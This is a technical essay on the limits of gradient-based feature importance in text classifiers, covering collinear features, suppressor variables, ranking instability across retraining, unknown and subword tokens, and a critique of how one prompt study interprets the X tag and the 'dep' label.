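In a linear model, the variance due to a feature equals both its lower and upper bounds. In the sine example, the signed average for x is practically zero and the mean square is 0.5, so the variance due to x could be anywhere between about 0 and 0.5. When the bounds are far apart, the gradient is not a reliable way to rank the feature.

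Linguistic shares are not independent, if only because they sum to 1, so these bounds do not strictly apply to them. Heredia (2026), in *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions*, gives an inequality for shares that follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random proportions:

variance of f ≤ (1/A) × average of [Σᵢ xᵢgᵢ² − (Σᵢ xᵢgᵢ)²].

Here gᵢ is the partial derivative with respect to share xᵢ, and A is the sum of the distribution's parameters, which is larger when texts are more alike. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the partial derivatives, weighted by the shares. Adding the same constant to every partial derivative leaves this variance unchanged, so the free part does not affect the bound.

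The inequality limits the shares as a group, not each tag's share separately. Heredia also derives bounds for separate groups of inputs, but these hold only if the groups are independent. Parts of speech and dependency labels are not independent, since both describe the same words.

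## Correlated features

Linguistic features overlap a great deal. Texts with many pronouns tend to have many subjects, because pronouns are often subjects, and many of a parser's labels repeat what a tagger has already recorded. Statisticians call features collinear when they are so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. The partial derivative for one such feature measures how the model's output changes when that feature changes and the other stays fixed. Real texts rarely vary in this way, so the training data contain little evidence about how large the derivative should be.

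### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a dataset contains the same feature twice, for example because two programs both counted pronouns. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ on the copies adds w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x to the logit, so only the sum of the weights affects its predictions. If the best sum is 2, every pair of weights that adds up to 2 predicts equally well. The table shows four such pairs in a model with a third, unrelated feature that has a weight of 1.5. All features are measured in standard deviations.

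| Weights on the copies | Effect of one more unit of pronouns | Highest-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | first copy |
| (0.4, 1.6) | 2 | second copy |
| (1, 1) | 2 | third feature |
| (5, −3) | 2 | first copy |

Pronouns have a larger effect than the third feature in every row, but splitting the pronoun weight equally between the two copies ranks the third feature first by gradient magnitude. If there were ten copies with weights of 0.2 each, they would rank in the bottom ten places. Weights with opposite signs make pronouns look more important than they are. In the last row, the gradient magnitudes are 5 and 3, but the logit rises by only 2 when the pronoun count rises by one unit.

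The training method determines which row a researcher gets. Weight decay favours (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares. A penalty on the absolute values, known as the lasso, rules out (5, −3) but is the same for all divisions without negative weights. Without any penalty, the difference between the two weights stays at its random starting value. Starting weights of (0.3, −0.1) lead to (1.2, 0.8), and starting weights of (−0.1, 0.3) lead to (0.8, 1.2), so the random start determines which copy ranks higher. The same holds for the first-layer weights of a neural network.

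Exact copies are rare, but near copies behave almost the same way. If two standardised features have a correlation of ρ, moving an amount δ of weight from one to the other changes the logit by δ times the difference between the features. This change has a standard deviation of δ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.99, changing the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0) changes a typical logit by 0.14, while the pair's whole contribution has a standard deviation of about 2. It would take a large training set, or very clean labels, to show which division of the weight is better.

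### Whitespace and unresolved links

In their prompt study, Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat whitespace and the unresolved label "dep" as separate signals. They interpret "dep" as a sign of technical noun phrases and command fragments. Their published rates suggest the two features mostly count the same tokens.

| Prompt dataset | "dep" (% of tokens) | Whitespace (% of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1k-business | 0.95 | none found |
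| BoredHumans | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| dolly-15k | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| medical-o1 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| OASST1 | 2.18 | 1.90 |
| Self-Instruct | 6.11 | 5.04 |
| ShareGPT | 5.77 | 5.17 |

The correlation between these two columns, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues do not calculate, is 0.987 if the missing whitespace rate counts as zero and 0.997 without the business prompts. Seven averages are not much data, and two features can rise and fall together across datasets without doing so from text to text. Another part of the study provides some evidence about single prompts by relating linguistic features to ratings of the answers that prompts received. Across 10,000 prompts with ratings by GPT-4, the correlation with the rating was −0.320 for "dep" and −0.308 for whitespace. Across 2,000 prompts with human ratings, it was −0.128 and −0.127. Features that are near copies of each other would give such similar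 results, but unrelated features could also do so by coincidence.

According to an old version of spaCy's *Annotation Specs*, any whitespace beyond a single space, such as a line break, becomes a separate token. A line break has no grammatical relation to any word, so the simplest explanation of the rates is that the parser labels most whitespace tokens "dep". Whitespace would then account for 76% to 96% of the unresolved links in the six datasets that contain any. The business prompts show that the label must have other sources too. For example, spaCy's documentation says the parser replaces labels that are rare in its training data with "dep". Counting the whitespace tokens labeled "dep" would show whether the explanation is right. If it is, "dep" reflects the layout of a prompt much more than its noun phrases.

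The gradient scores for domain routing fit this account. Adding parts of speech, which include whitespace, to the dependency labels lowers the score of "dep" by 65%, from 1.85 to 0.639. Other features change far less between the separate networks and the combined one. Whitespace falls by 18%, roots by 12% and nouns by 9%, while the X tag rises by 10%, so a general change in the scale of the logits cannot explain the fall in "dep". In the combined network, the scores of whitespace and "dep" add up to 2.33, which is not far from what each scores without the other (2.07 for whitespace and 1.85 for "dep"). This is roughly the expected result if the two features split the score for one property of the text, with most of it going to whitespace.

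The same process probably explains why "dep" falls from first place to outside the top five in prompt filtering. Each ranking may correctly describe its own network, but neither establishes how much the property behind the label matters.

A feature's score does not always fall when the network also receives a near copy of that feature. Prepositions have both a part-of-speech tag and a dependency label, and the rates of the two differ by at most 0.35 percentage points in any of the seven datasets. In the filtering network that receives only parts of speech, the preposition tag is not among the five highest-scoring features, so its score is at most 0.346. In the network that also receives dependency labels, the tag scores 0.561. The combined network may give the tag and the label weights with opposite signs, such as 5 and −3, which would make it sensitive to the small difference between their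 counts. It may also weigh prepositions differently for an unrelated reason. The published scores are absolute values, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Features that cancel noise

Opposite weights on correlated features are sometimes exactly what a classifier needs. Suppose it has to recognise a speech disorder from automatic transcripts. Let z be 1 for speakers with the disorder and −1 for everyone else. The first feature is the rate of "um", which the disorder raises. But the software also mistakes background noise η for "um", so x₁ = z + η. The second feature is the background noise itself, x₂ = η, and it is equally common in both groups. With weights of (1, −1), the logit is

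x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z,

and the classifier is right every time. Background noise is a suppressor variable, like text length in the earlier example with letters and reports.

Usually the two features share only part of their noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for this case. They assume Gaussian noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two features and a correlation of c between the noises, and they scale the weights to a length of 1:

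w₁ = α, w₂ = −α × cs₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²).

The ratio cs₁/s₂ is the slope from regressing the first feature's noise on the second's. The classifier thus estimates the noise in x₁ from x₂ and subtracts the estimate. The suppressor gets no weight only if c is zero, and it gets more weight than the informative feature if |c|s₁ is larger than s₂.

The next table shows this for one setting that Wilming and colleagues illustrate, with s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8. The best classifier that uses only x₁ is correct 87% of the time, compared with 97% for the best one that uses both features.

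| Measure | "Um" (x₁) | Background noise (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gradient magnitude | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gradient magnitude per standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy lost when the average replaces the feature | 47 points | 10 points |
| Accuracy lost when its values are shuffled | 47 points | 16 points |
| Covariance with the classifier's output | 0.91 | 0 |

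The suppressor ranks first by plain gradient magnitude. Standardising the gradients prevents this in the two-feature model, because the suppressor's standardised gradient always equals the informative feature's multiplied by the correlation between the two, here 0.53. The suppressor could still rank above a third feature that carries weak but real evidence about the disorder.

A large gradient therefore does not prove that a feature is associated with the label, though the argument does not challenge the idea that the classifier relies on that feature. Gradients lack what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property, which a method has if every feature to which it gives significant importance is statistically related to the label.

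Permutation scores, a common measure of reliance, record how much a model's errors grow when someone shuffles one feature's values among the texts. Wilming and colleagues show that shuffling the suppressor raises the mean squared error by 2α²c²s₁², which is above zero whenever the noises are correlated. For the informative feature, the rise is larger by 2α. In the table, shuffling background noise lowers accuracy more than replacing it with its average, because after shuffling the classifier subtracts another recording's noise and leaves the original noise in place. Permutation scores therefore also credit suppressors, so researchers cannot measure association by switching to them. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, also give suppressors non-zero scores.

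As in the earlier hiring model example, weights alone do not show whether a feature is evidence or only cancels noise. Anyone with the labelled texts can look for likely suppressors by comparing each feature's gradient with its correlation to the label. A large gradient and a near-zero correlation suggest a suppressor, but they can also come from a nonlinear relation or an interaction between features.

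### The pattern method

Haufe and co-workers proposed a different score for linear models in 2014. Wilming and colleagues describe this score, the pattern, as the covariance between a feature and the model's output:

pattern score of feature j = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)).

In the first example with "um", the output is z, so the scores are Cov(z + η, z) = 1 and Cov(η, z) = 0. The suppressor also scores zero when the features share only part of their noise, because

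Cov(x₂, f) = α(cs₁s₂ − (cs₁/s₂) × s₂²) = 0.

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the method to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions and averages the scores over 40 splits of the data.

Pattern scores also avoid the problem of divided credit. In the model with two copies of the pronoun feature, the copies together contribute 2x to the logit in every row, so each copy has a covariance of 2 with the output, however the weight is split between them. Two networks with the same outputs on a set of texts have the same pattern scores on those texts, even if their gradients differ. Computing the scores for a text classifier takes only the feature values and the logit differences.

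Pattern scores measure the association between a feature and the output across texts, so a feature can score high even if the model doesn't use it at all. In the study of response quality by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the type-to-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.257 with GPT-4's ratings. This fell to 0.024 once they controlled for the length of the prompt. Longer texts repeat more words and so have lower ratios. If a model predicted ratings from length alone, the ratio would still have a substantial pattern score, although changing the ratio at a fixed length would not affect the output.

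A covariance also misses some nonlinear relations. For example, it can be zero when a classifier gives high scores to texts in the middle of a feature's range and low scores to texts at both ends. A measure called FIRM handles this case by computing the average output at each value of the feature and then how much those averages vary. Wilming and colleagues prove that FIRM also gives the suppressor a score of zero in their example. In practice, the average output at each value is hard to estimate when there are few texts.

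### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

With two copies of a feature, the random starting weights can decide which copy ranks higher. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about feature rankings in general. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's importance score for j is higher.
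- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in most writing about explanations. It means agreement with the importance scores, whether or not those scores match what the model does.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order a pair of features differently. Suppose model f gives feature j a higher score than feature k, and model g gives k the higher score. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is stable, j comes first for both models. But g gives k the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to g. If k comes first instead, the ranking is not faithful to f for the same reason.

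This proof holds for any method of computing the scores, so it covers mean absolute gradients too. It also assumes most of what it proves. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a fixed ranking obviously cannot agree with models that disagree with each other. The proof's practical relevance depends on whether training produces models that disagree.

They argue that it does by considering two interchangeable features, which can be swapped without changing the statistics of the data. Swapping the two inputs of a trained network gives another network with the same expected loss but with the two importance scores exchanged. If training favours neither feature, both networks are equally likely, so each feature ranks first in half of retraining runs on average.

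The argument does not cover ties. Weight decay divides the weight equally between exact copies of a feature, so neither copy ranks first. Caraker and colleagues assume that exact ties never happen, and they note that their justification for this is informal. Models with a single best solution are also an exception. A linear classifier with weight decay on all its feature weights reaches the same weights from any starting point if it is trained to convergence on the same data. A new random seed therefore cannot reverse its ranking, although new data can. Neural networks have many good solutions, so this exception rarely applies to them.

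Real features are seldom interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make a ranking flip. The features must also have similar importance. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average scores over many training runs, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from run to run. If the difference follows a normal distribution, a single run reverses the average order with probability

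Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% if Δ is zero, 16% if Δ equals σ and 2% if Δ is twice σ. Caraker and colleagues tested this formula on 1,325 correlated pairs of features from six datasets. For ratios between 0.5 and 1, it predicted reversals in 22.7% of runs, and they found 22.9%. For ratios below 0.5 it predicted 40%, but they found only 18%.

A dataset of breast tumour measurements illustrates both conditions. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal average importance in one type of model, and 48% of training runs ranked them in the less common order. The mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and 2% of runs ranked them in the less common order. In a dataset of loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a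 correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and every run ranked age higher.

### How often rankings flipped

Caraker and colleagues used the same tumour dataset to compare neural networks with other models. Its 30 features form 435 pairs. They call a pair unstable if more than 10% of training runs rank its features in the less common order. They trained 20 neural networks, scored the features with a version of SHAP, and found that 380 pairs (87%) were unstable. For XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable.

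They also checked how much of the instability came from SHAP itself, which has to use random samples for neural networks. When they repeated the calculation 20 times for a single network, 47 pairs were unstable. With four times as many background samples, only 18 were. Sampling noise therefore explains a small part of the 380.

The 87% is good evidence that rankings from neural networks can be very unstable, but it is not an estimate for text classifiers. Tumour measurements overlap unusually strongly, since radius, perimeter and area all describe size. The percentages also cover all pairs, including weakly correlated ones, so correlation may not be the cause in every case. In addition, each training run used a different training-test split. When every run used the same data, the number of unstable pairs for XGBoost fell from 162 to 102 (23% of all pairs). Caraker and colleagues do not give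 a matching figure for neural networks.

Switching to a different importance score did not help. In a separate comparison on the tumour data with XGBoost, 41% of pairs were unstable with SHAP and 91% with permutation scores. Most pairs that were unstable with SHAP were also unstable with permutation scores.

The evidence for text is thinner and more mixed. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the 20 Newsgroups collection of online posts, using weighted counts of up to 1,000 words as features. The top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of the posts. But only two pairs of words exceeded the 10% threshold, and the least stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", changed order in 18.6% of cases. They attribute the small number of unstable pairs to the weak correlations between most word counts. Measured linguistic features overlap much more than single words do, so their rankings may be less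 stable than this result suggests.

The other text experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model, and ranked tokens by how much attention they received. Adding random noise to the attention weights made 88% of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens unstable. Ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews with five different seeds made only 14.5% unstable, and training three times as long did not change that figure. The noise was far larger than the changes from fine-tuning, so the lower figure is more realistic. With only five runs, a single disagreement is enough to exceed the 10% threshold, so the test is rather strict. Caraker and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the experiment does not show that correlation between neighbouring words caused the reversals.

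These experiments all used SHAP, permutation or attention scores rather than gradients. The example with two copies shows that gradient rankings can flip for the same reason, but measuring how often they do so in text classifiers requires separate retraining experiments.

### Scoring the correlated group as one

One remedy is to stop ranking near copies against each other and give them a joint score. The natural first step, adding up their mean absolute gradients, does not work reliably. In the example with two copies, the sum is 2 for the first three divisions of the weight but 8 for (5, −3). Adding the signed derivatives within each text, and only then taking the absolute value and averaging, gives 2 in every case:

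joint score = average of |∂f/∂x₁ + ∂f/∂x₂| over all texts.

A joint score measures how the output responds when both features rise together by one standard deviation, which is how near copies vary. If two features tend to move in opposite directions, one of them needs its sign reversed first. For the prompt study, a joint score for whitespace and "dep" would measure how strongly each network responds to layout, regardless of how that response is split between the two features.

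This kind of joint score is safe only for near copies. In the first example with a suppressor, the derivatives are 1 and −1, so "um" and background noise would have a joint score of zero. That is correct for a rise in background noise, which raises both features equally and doesn't change the output. But the classifier depends entirely on these two features, and a reader would conclude from the zero that it doesn't depend on them at all. When the features in a group also carry separate information, it is better to remove the whole group and measure the loss of accuracy.

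The analyst also has to decide which features belong together. Caraker and colleagues group features whose correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This rule would group whitespace and "dep" if their correlation within texts is similar to their correlation between datasets. But it can miss overlap that involves many features at once. If 18 shares sum to 1, for example, each one is an exact function of the other 17. Yet if they all have the same variance and the same correlation with each other, every pairwise correlation is only −1/17, or about −0.06. Regressing each feature on all the others finds this kind of overlap.

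A researcher who trains a classifier only to study language can more simply delete one feature from each nearly identical pair before training. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and the remaining feature gets all the importance that the two would have shared. It doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use, because retraining without the deleted features produces a different model.

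### Reporting ties and averaging over models

The theorem leaves room for rankings that are faithful to the average model and stable, as long as they need not be complete. Such a ranking reports a tie where the order is unreliable. Caraker and colleagues decide between a tie and a ranking by training M models and computing

Z = |average difference in score| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M).

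They report a tie if Z is below 1.96. They suggest starting with five models and increasing to 25 or more for doubtful pairs.

This test applies to the average order over many training runs, not the order in a single run. With 25 models, Z reaches 1.96 when Δ/σ is 0.39. By the formula above, a single retrained model would still reverse the order about 35% of the time. A pair can therefore pass the test even though any one network's ranking of it is unreliable. For a ranking from a single network, the share of training runs that reverse the order is more informative than Z.

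Ties can also be hard to present because the features do not always fall into separate groups. Feature A may tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks clearly above C. Publishing the scores with their spread over training runs avoids this problem.

Caraker and colleagues favour averaging the scores themselves, a method they call DASH. They train many models with different random seeds, compute each feature's importance in every model and take the mean. If the runs are independent, the mean over M models has 1/M of the variance of a single score. In simulations with correlated groups of features, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. Keeping reversals below 5% takes about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models, a number that grows quickly as two features become closer in importance. For the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, where Δ/σ is about 0.15, this comes to 120 models.

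Caraker and colleagues also report that reversals for this pair fell from 45% with a single model to 30% with averages of 25 models and to zero with averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because they had trained only 50 models. If they drew each average without repeating a model, every average of 50 contained the same models and was identical. Their formula predicts reversals in about 14% of independent averages of that size.

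Applying the method to gradients raises two further problems. A network with steeper logits would dominate the mean, so each network's scores need rescaling first. Taking absolute values also prevents weights of opposite sign from cancelling. If half the networks have weights of (5, −3) on two copies and the other half have (−3, 5), both copies get an average score of 4, although each network's net weight on the shared property is only 2. Near copies should therefore be scored jointly in each network before averaging.

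Training 25 small networks on a few dozen linguistic features takes little compute, and a linguist is usually better off studying the average, since the quirks of one training run are of no interest. An auditor, however, has to judge one particular classifier. If that classifier puts most of its weight on one of two nearly identical features, averaging over retrained models will consistently rate the two as about equally important, which is wrong for the classifier being audited.

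## Rare words and unknown vocabulary

The partial derivative for one of two correlated features describes changing that feature while the other stays fixed, which rarely happens in real texts. In a model that uses embeddings, the small change a derivative describes never happens, because a text contains either "good" or some other word, with nothing in between. Gradients are even harder to interpret for rare words, because the model may have no separate embedding for them, may split them into pieces, or may have seen them too seldom to learn a useful vector. Rare words also affect classifiers that use measured features, since a tagger has to label every word, including those it doesn't recognize.

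### No word is a small step away

The step that turns a token into its embedding has no derivative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that a program can therefore trace the gradient back to the embedding but not to the word.

Suppose a sentiment model gives each word a single number e: −2 for "awful", −1 for "bad", 0 for "okay", 1 for "good" and 2 for "great". Two possible formulas for the logit are

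f(e) = 0.5e and h(e) = 0.5e − 0.08 sin(2πe).

The sine is zero at every whole number, so f and h give the same logit for every word, and so for every text. But the slope of f is 0.5 at every word, while the slope of h is almost zero, even though replacing "awful" with "great" raises h's logit by 2.

Real networks are unlikely to have such regular ripples. But training mostly evaluates a network at the vectors of real tokens, so the slopes around those vectors depend partly on the network's design and on how training went. Whether they predict what happens when one word replaces another is an empirical question. If g is the gradient at a word with embedding v, the estimated effect of replacing it with a word with embedding v′ is

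f(v′) − f(v) ≈ (v′ − v) · g.

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the two words. *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (2020) treats a text as a set of discrete words and measures the effect of a large change directly. It sets a word's embedding to zero and runs the model again to measure the word's importance.

Integrated gradients computes gradients at many more points that don't correspond to any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) measures how far each point on the path is from the nearest real word, and chooses a path that keeps these distances small. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for real words near each one. However, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* reports that the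 discretized version gave no consistent improvement on the language model RoBERTa. Even a path made only of real words would not fully solve the problem, because the gradient at a real word still measures the slope towards points where there are no words.

Measured features also change in steps, which are large for rare features. In a prompt of 20 tokens, one token with a rare tag raises that tag's share from 0 to 0.05. If 16% of prompts have one such token and the rest have none, the average share is 0.008 and the standard deviation is 0.018. The smallest possible change is then 2.7 standard deviations, so a gradient per standard deviation describes changes much smaller than any edit to such a prompt could produce.

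### One vector for all unknown words

Many classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and use one shared embedding, often written UNK, for every word outside it. If "pelmeni" and "insipid" are both outside the vocabulary, the network receives "The pelmeni were insipid" as "the UNK were UNK". If "gnocchi" and "sublime" are also outside it, the network receives the same input for "The gnocchi were sublime".

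The gradient may be larger for the last word than for the second because the network treats the two positions differently. It would be just as large with any other unknown word at the end. The classifier cannot distinguish "insipid" from "sublime", so a high score for "insipid" shows only that the classifier is sensitive to the shared vector in that position.

A global ranking that lists scores by spelling can hide the fact that the classifier treats all unknown words as the same token. "Pelmeni" and "insipid" may get different average scores over a collection of reviews, but only because they occur in different contexts. It is more accurate to give all unknown words a single entry, which can deserve a high rank. In e-mail, for instance, deliberate misspellings may make unknown words common in spam, so a classifier can treat any unknown word as evidence of spam.

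The shared vector causes two further problems. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* mentions UNK as a possible baseline for integrated gradients. Every unknown word is then identical to the baseline and scores zero, even if the unknown words decide the prediction. The second problem is that UNK never occurs in training if the vocabulary includes every word in the training texts, so its vector may still have its random starting value. Developers can prevent this by replacing some rare words with UNK during training.

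### Words in pieces

Newer models mostly avoid unknown words by splitting them into pieces. *More Than Words* (2021) gives the example of "ailments", which a model may receive as "ai", "lm" and "ents". Each piece has its own embedding and gets its own score, but readers usually want one score for the word.

Researchers combine the pieces' scores in different ways. *More Than Words* uses the average, *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the maximum, and *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses the sum, which keeps its SHAP values additive. The choice can rank the same word first or last, as these invented scores show.

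| Word | Scores of the pieces | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ailments" | 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "patient" | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** | **0.40** |
| "old" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

"Ailments" ranks first by the sum, second by the maximum and third by the average.

Summing the scores of a word's pieces suits contribution scores, as it does for feature groups, but pieces with opposite signs cancel. If the pieces contribute +0.5, −0.4 and +0.1, the word contributes +0.2, while the maximum is +0.5. The choice between the sum and the maximum is less clear for gradient magnitudes. The sum of the L2 norms measures the largest first-order response when every piece's vector can move by the same small distance, and the maximum measures the largest when only one piece's vector can move. Neither measures the effect of replacing the word, since the new word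 may have a different number of pieces.

The number of pieces in a word affects its ranking even if the scores are pure noise. Suppose every piece gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. A word with one piece scores above 0.9 in 10% of cases. A word with three pieces does so in 27% of cases if its score is the maximum over its pieces, but in only 0.45% if it is the average. Since rare words tend to have more pieces, the maximum favours them in a list of top words and the average keeps them out. *Learning to Explain* adopts its rule so that differences in how words are split do not affect the evaluation. The rule gives all methods the same units but doesn't remove the advantage of words with more pieces.

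Researchers can also publish the scores of the pieces. *DePass* (2025), which introduces a way to trace a language model's output back to its input, finds that a word's score may spread over its pieces. It suggests that a high score for one piece can indicate what triggers the model's memory of the whole word, a detail that a pooled score would hide.

Cleaning up the words in a ranking can also make them differ from the model's input. *Explaining News Bias Detection* splits strings such as "nationalismfueled" and turns "dmnboasted" into "boasted". This makes the list easier to read, but if the model received the original string, the score shows how the model handles that string and may differ from the score for the normal word.

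### Frequency and embedding length

For a token with gradient g and embedding e, gradient times input can be written as

g · e = |g| × |e| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. If two words have the same gradient and their embeddings point in the same direction, a word with an embedding three times as long gets three times the score. The gradient norm would be the same for both.

*Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) studied embeddings that give each word one vector regardless of context. It found that the vector's length reflects how informative the word is, and does so better after a correction for word frequency. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding therefore brings in information about the word's frequency and general use, which may have little to do with the classifier's task.

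Frequency can affect the direction of an embedding too. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found a direction in GPT-2's output embeddings that closely tracks word frequency. GPT-2 uses the same table for its input embeddings, so they also contain this direction. Suppose each embedding has two coordinates, the first for frequency and the second for sentiment. "Film" has the embedding (3, 0.5), "turgid" has (0.5, 1), and both have the gradient (0.4, 1). Gradient times input is 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 for "film" and 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 for "turgid". The common word ranks first, although "turgid" has the larger sentiment term. This ranking is correct when each word is compared with the zero vector, because replacing a word with zero also removes its frequency coordinate. Comparing each word with a neutral word of similar frequency would cancel most of the frequency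 term.

Neither study measured how word frequency affects gradient times input in a text classifier. They show that frequency can affect the score, but not how much it changes the rankings.

When a model learns its embeddings from scratch by plain gradient descent without weight decay, a word's input embedding changes only when the word occurs in the training texts, so the vector of a very rare word stays close to its random starting value. With weight decay, the vector may shrink towards zero instead. A word such as "salmonella" may then score low in a restaurant review because the classifier has not learned to respond to it. The low score accurately describes the classifier, but it does not mean that the word is weak evidence of a bad review.

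Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) show in *Explanation Bias is a Product* that token scores can follow a pattern even when no token carries information about the label. They fine-tuned the language models BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 random sequences of full stops and commas, each 20 tokens long and with a random label. The models performed at chance level. With ModernBERT, integrated gradients gave the top score to full stops more often than to commas, while plain gradients strongly favoured the first position. Some of this may correctly describe the models, because a model can respond more strongly to one token than to another even if this doesn't help it predict the label. But the methods gave different patterns for the same models, so the models' behaviour cannot be the only cause.

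Summing scores over many texts favours common words, just as it favours common parts of speech. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns that noise alone can give a word like "the" a high total. *TopEx* (2023) optionally divides each word's total by its number of occurrences.

Dividing by the count creates the opposite problem for rare words. Suppose "refund" has an average score of 0.8 over 50 occurrences, while 5,000 other words occur once each, and noise gives 1% of them a score above 0.8. About 50 meaningless words then rank above "refund". Requiring a minimum number of occurrences removes most of them, but also removes any rare word that the classifier does use.

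### What the X tag counts

In their prompt study, Zhang, Lin and colleagues also measure the share of the X part-of-speech tag, which they describe as unknown vocabulary. In domain routing, X scored 0.871, second only to whitespace among parts of speech. They attribute the score to code identifiers such as "np.array", medical abbreviations such as "CBC" (complete blood count) and stock symbols such as "AAPL".

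Universal Dependencies, the project that maintains the tag as part of a common set of grammatical labels for many languages, defines it differently. Universal Dependencies' *X* reserves the tag for words that cannot receive a real part of speech, such as gibberish, word fragments and foreign words that the annotator leaves unanalysed. It discourages using X for words that clearly belong to the language, even unusual ones, so a word that is new to a model can still be a noun. An older scheme, Google's *universal pos tags*, did list abbreviations under X, along with foreign words and typos, which may explain the study's interpretation.

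Few of the study's examples fit the categories that spaCy, its tagging software, puts under X. The software predicts a detailed tag for each word, then converts it to a broader part of speech. spaCy's *Update POS/TAG tables in docs* lists six detailed English tags that become X: e-mail addresses, foreign words, list item markers, additional words in multi-word expressions, missing tags and unknown items. spaCy's documentation gives "sfpksdpsxmsa" as an example of X, and "NATO" and "HBO" as examples of proper nouns, which have their own category. "AAPL" would normally be a proper noun too, and "CBC" is a noun.

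The study used a small English model whose tagger predicts a tag for every token from its form and context, whether or not the word occurred in training. The tagger does not label a word X just because it is missing from a list. Explosion's *en_core_web_sm*, which describes version 3.7.1 of this model, lists no stored word vectors. Of the six detailed tags above, this version can predict four: those for e-mail addresses, foreign words, list item markers and unknown items.

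The X tag can even include some of the most common tokens in English. In an early English Universal Dependencies collection, the most frequent X tokens were "etc", "1" and "2". The number 2 was tagged X in 30 cases, such as at the start of a list item, and as an ordinary numeral in 145. Another 27% of the X tokens were parts of words that the writer had wrongly split.

### Business prompts and medical abbreviations

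The study's own tag counts also contradict the explanation by medical abbreviations:

| Prompt dataset | Share of X | Tokens per X |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1k-business | 0.0350 | 29 |
| BoredHumans | 0.0128 | 78 |
| ShareGPT | 0.0082 | 122 |
| Self-Instruct | 0.0075 | 133 |
| OASST1 | 0.0044 | 227 |
| dolly-15k | 0.0015 | 667 |
| medical-o1 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |

X is 70 times as frequent in the business prompts as in the medical ones, where it is rarer than in the study's general texts (0.003). Even if the medical prompts contain many abbreviations, the tagger evidently gives nearly all of them other tags. X could still help the network recognise medical prompts, because a text without X is unlikely to come from the business collection. The mean absolute gradient would be equally large if the network used X in this way.

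The explanation by code identifiers is harder to check because Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that X has the largest gradients for coding but do not give its share in the coding prompts. One table gives an average share of 0.005 for two datasets of reasoning prompts, which appear to be the medical and coding ones. If so, the coding share is about 0.01, since the medical share is close to zero. That is well above the share in general text but less than a third of the business share.

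It is unclear what the X tokens in the business prompts are. The parser's count of roots implies 0.053 sentences per token in these prompts, so there are about two X tokens for every three sentences. Tokens that appear this regularly look more like part of a template than technical vocabulary. They may be slots for the user to fill in, such as "[product]". Collections meant for reuse as prompts also have a much higher average share of X than collections meant for training models (0.027 compared with 0.003), which fits this guess but doesn't prove it. A list of the most common X tokens in each dataset would show whether it is right.

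If X mainly reflects one collection's template, it will not help a classifier recognise business prompts from other collections. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested their classifiers on new collections from the same five domains. A classifier with 55 linguistic features recognised only 12% of the new business prompts, while one with sentence embeddings recognised 94%. This shows that the linguistic features had captured patterns specific to the original business collection, although the test does not isolate X. The result weakens the study's rule of thumb that the share of X helps to identify a prompt's domain.

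### Scoring a label with its errors

Tagging errors matter most for rare tags. According to Explosion, the tagger gives 97.25% of tokens the correct detailed tag, which leaves about 2.75% wrong. X makes up about 0.8% of tokens in the study's comparison sample of the seven datasets. Some errors, such as confusing two verb forms, do not change the broader part of speech, but a few that do can outnumber the correct uses of a rare tag. Suppose 0.1% of tokens truly belong under X and the tagger finds them all. If one in twenty of its errors wrongly produces X, those errors add another 0.14% of tokens, so most tokens tagged X would be mistakes. The error rate may also be higher on prompts with code or template slots than on the texts Explosion used for testing.

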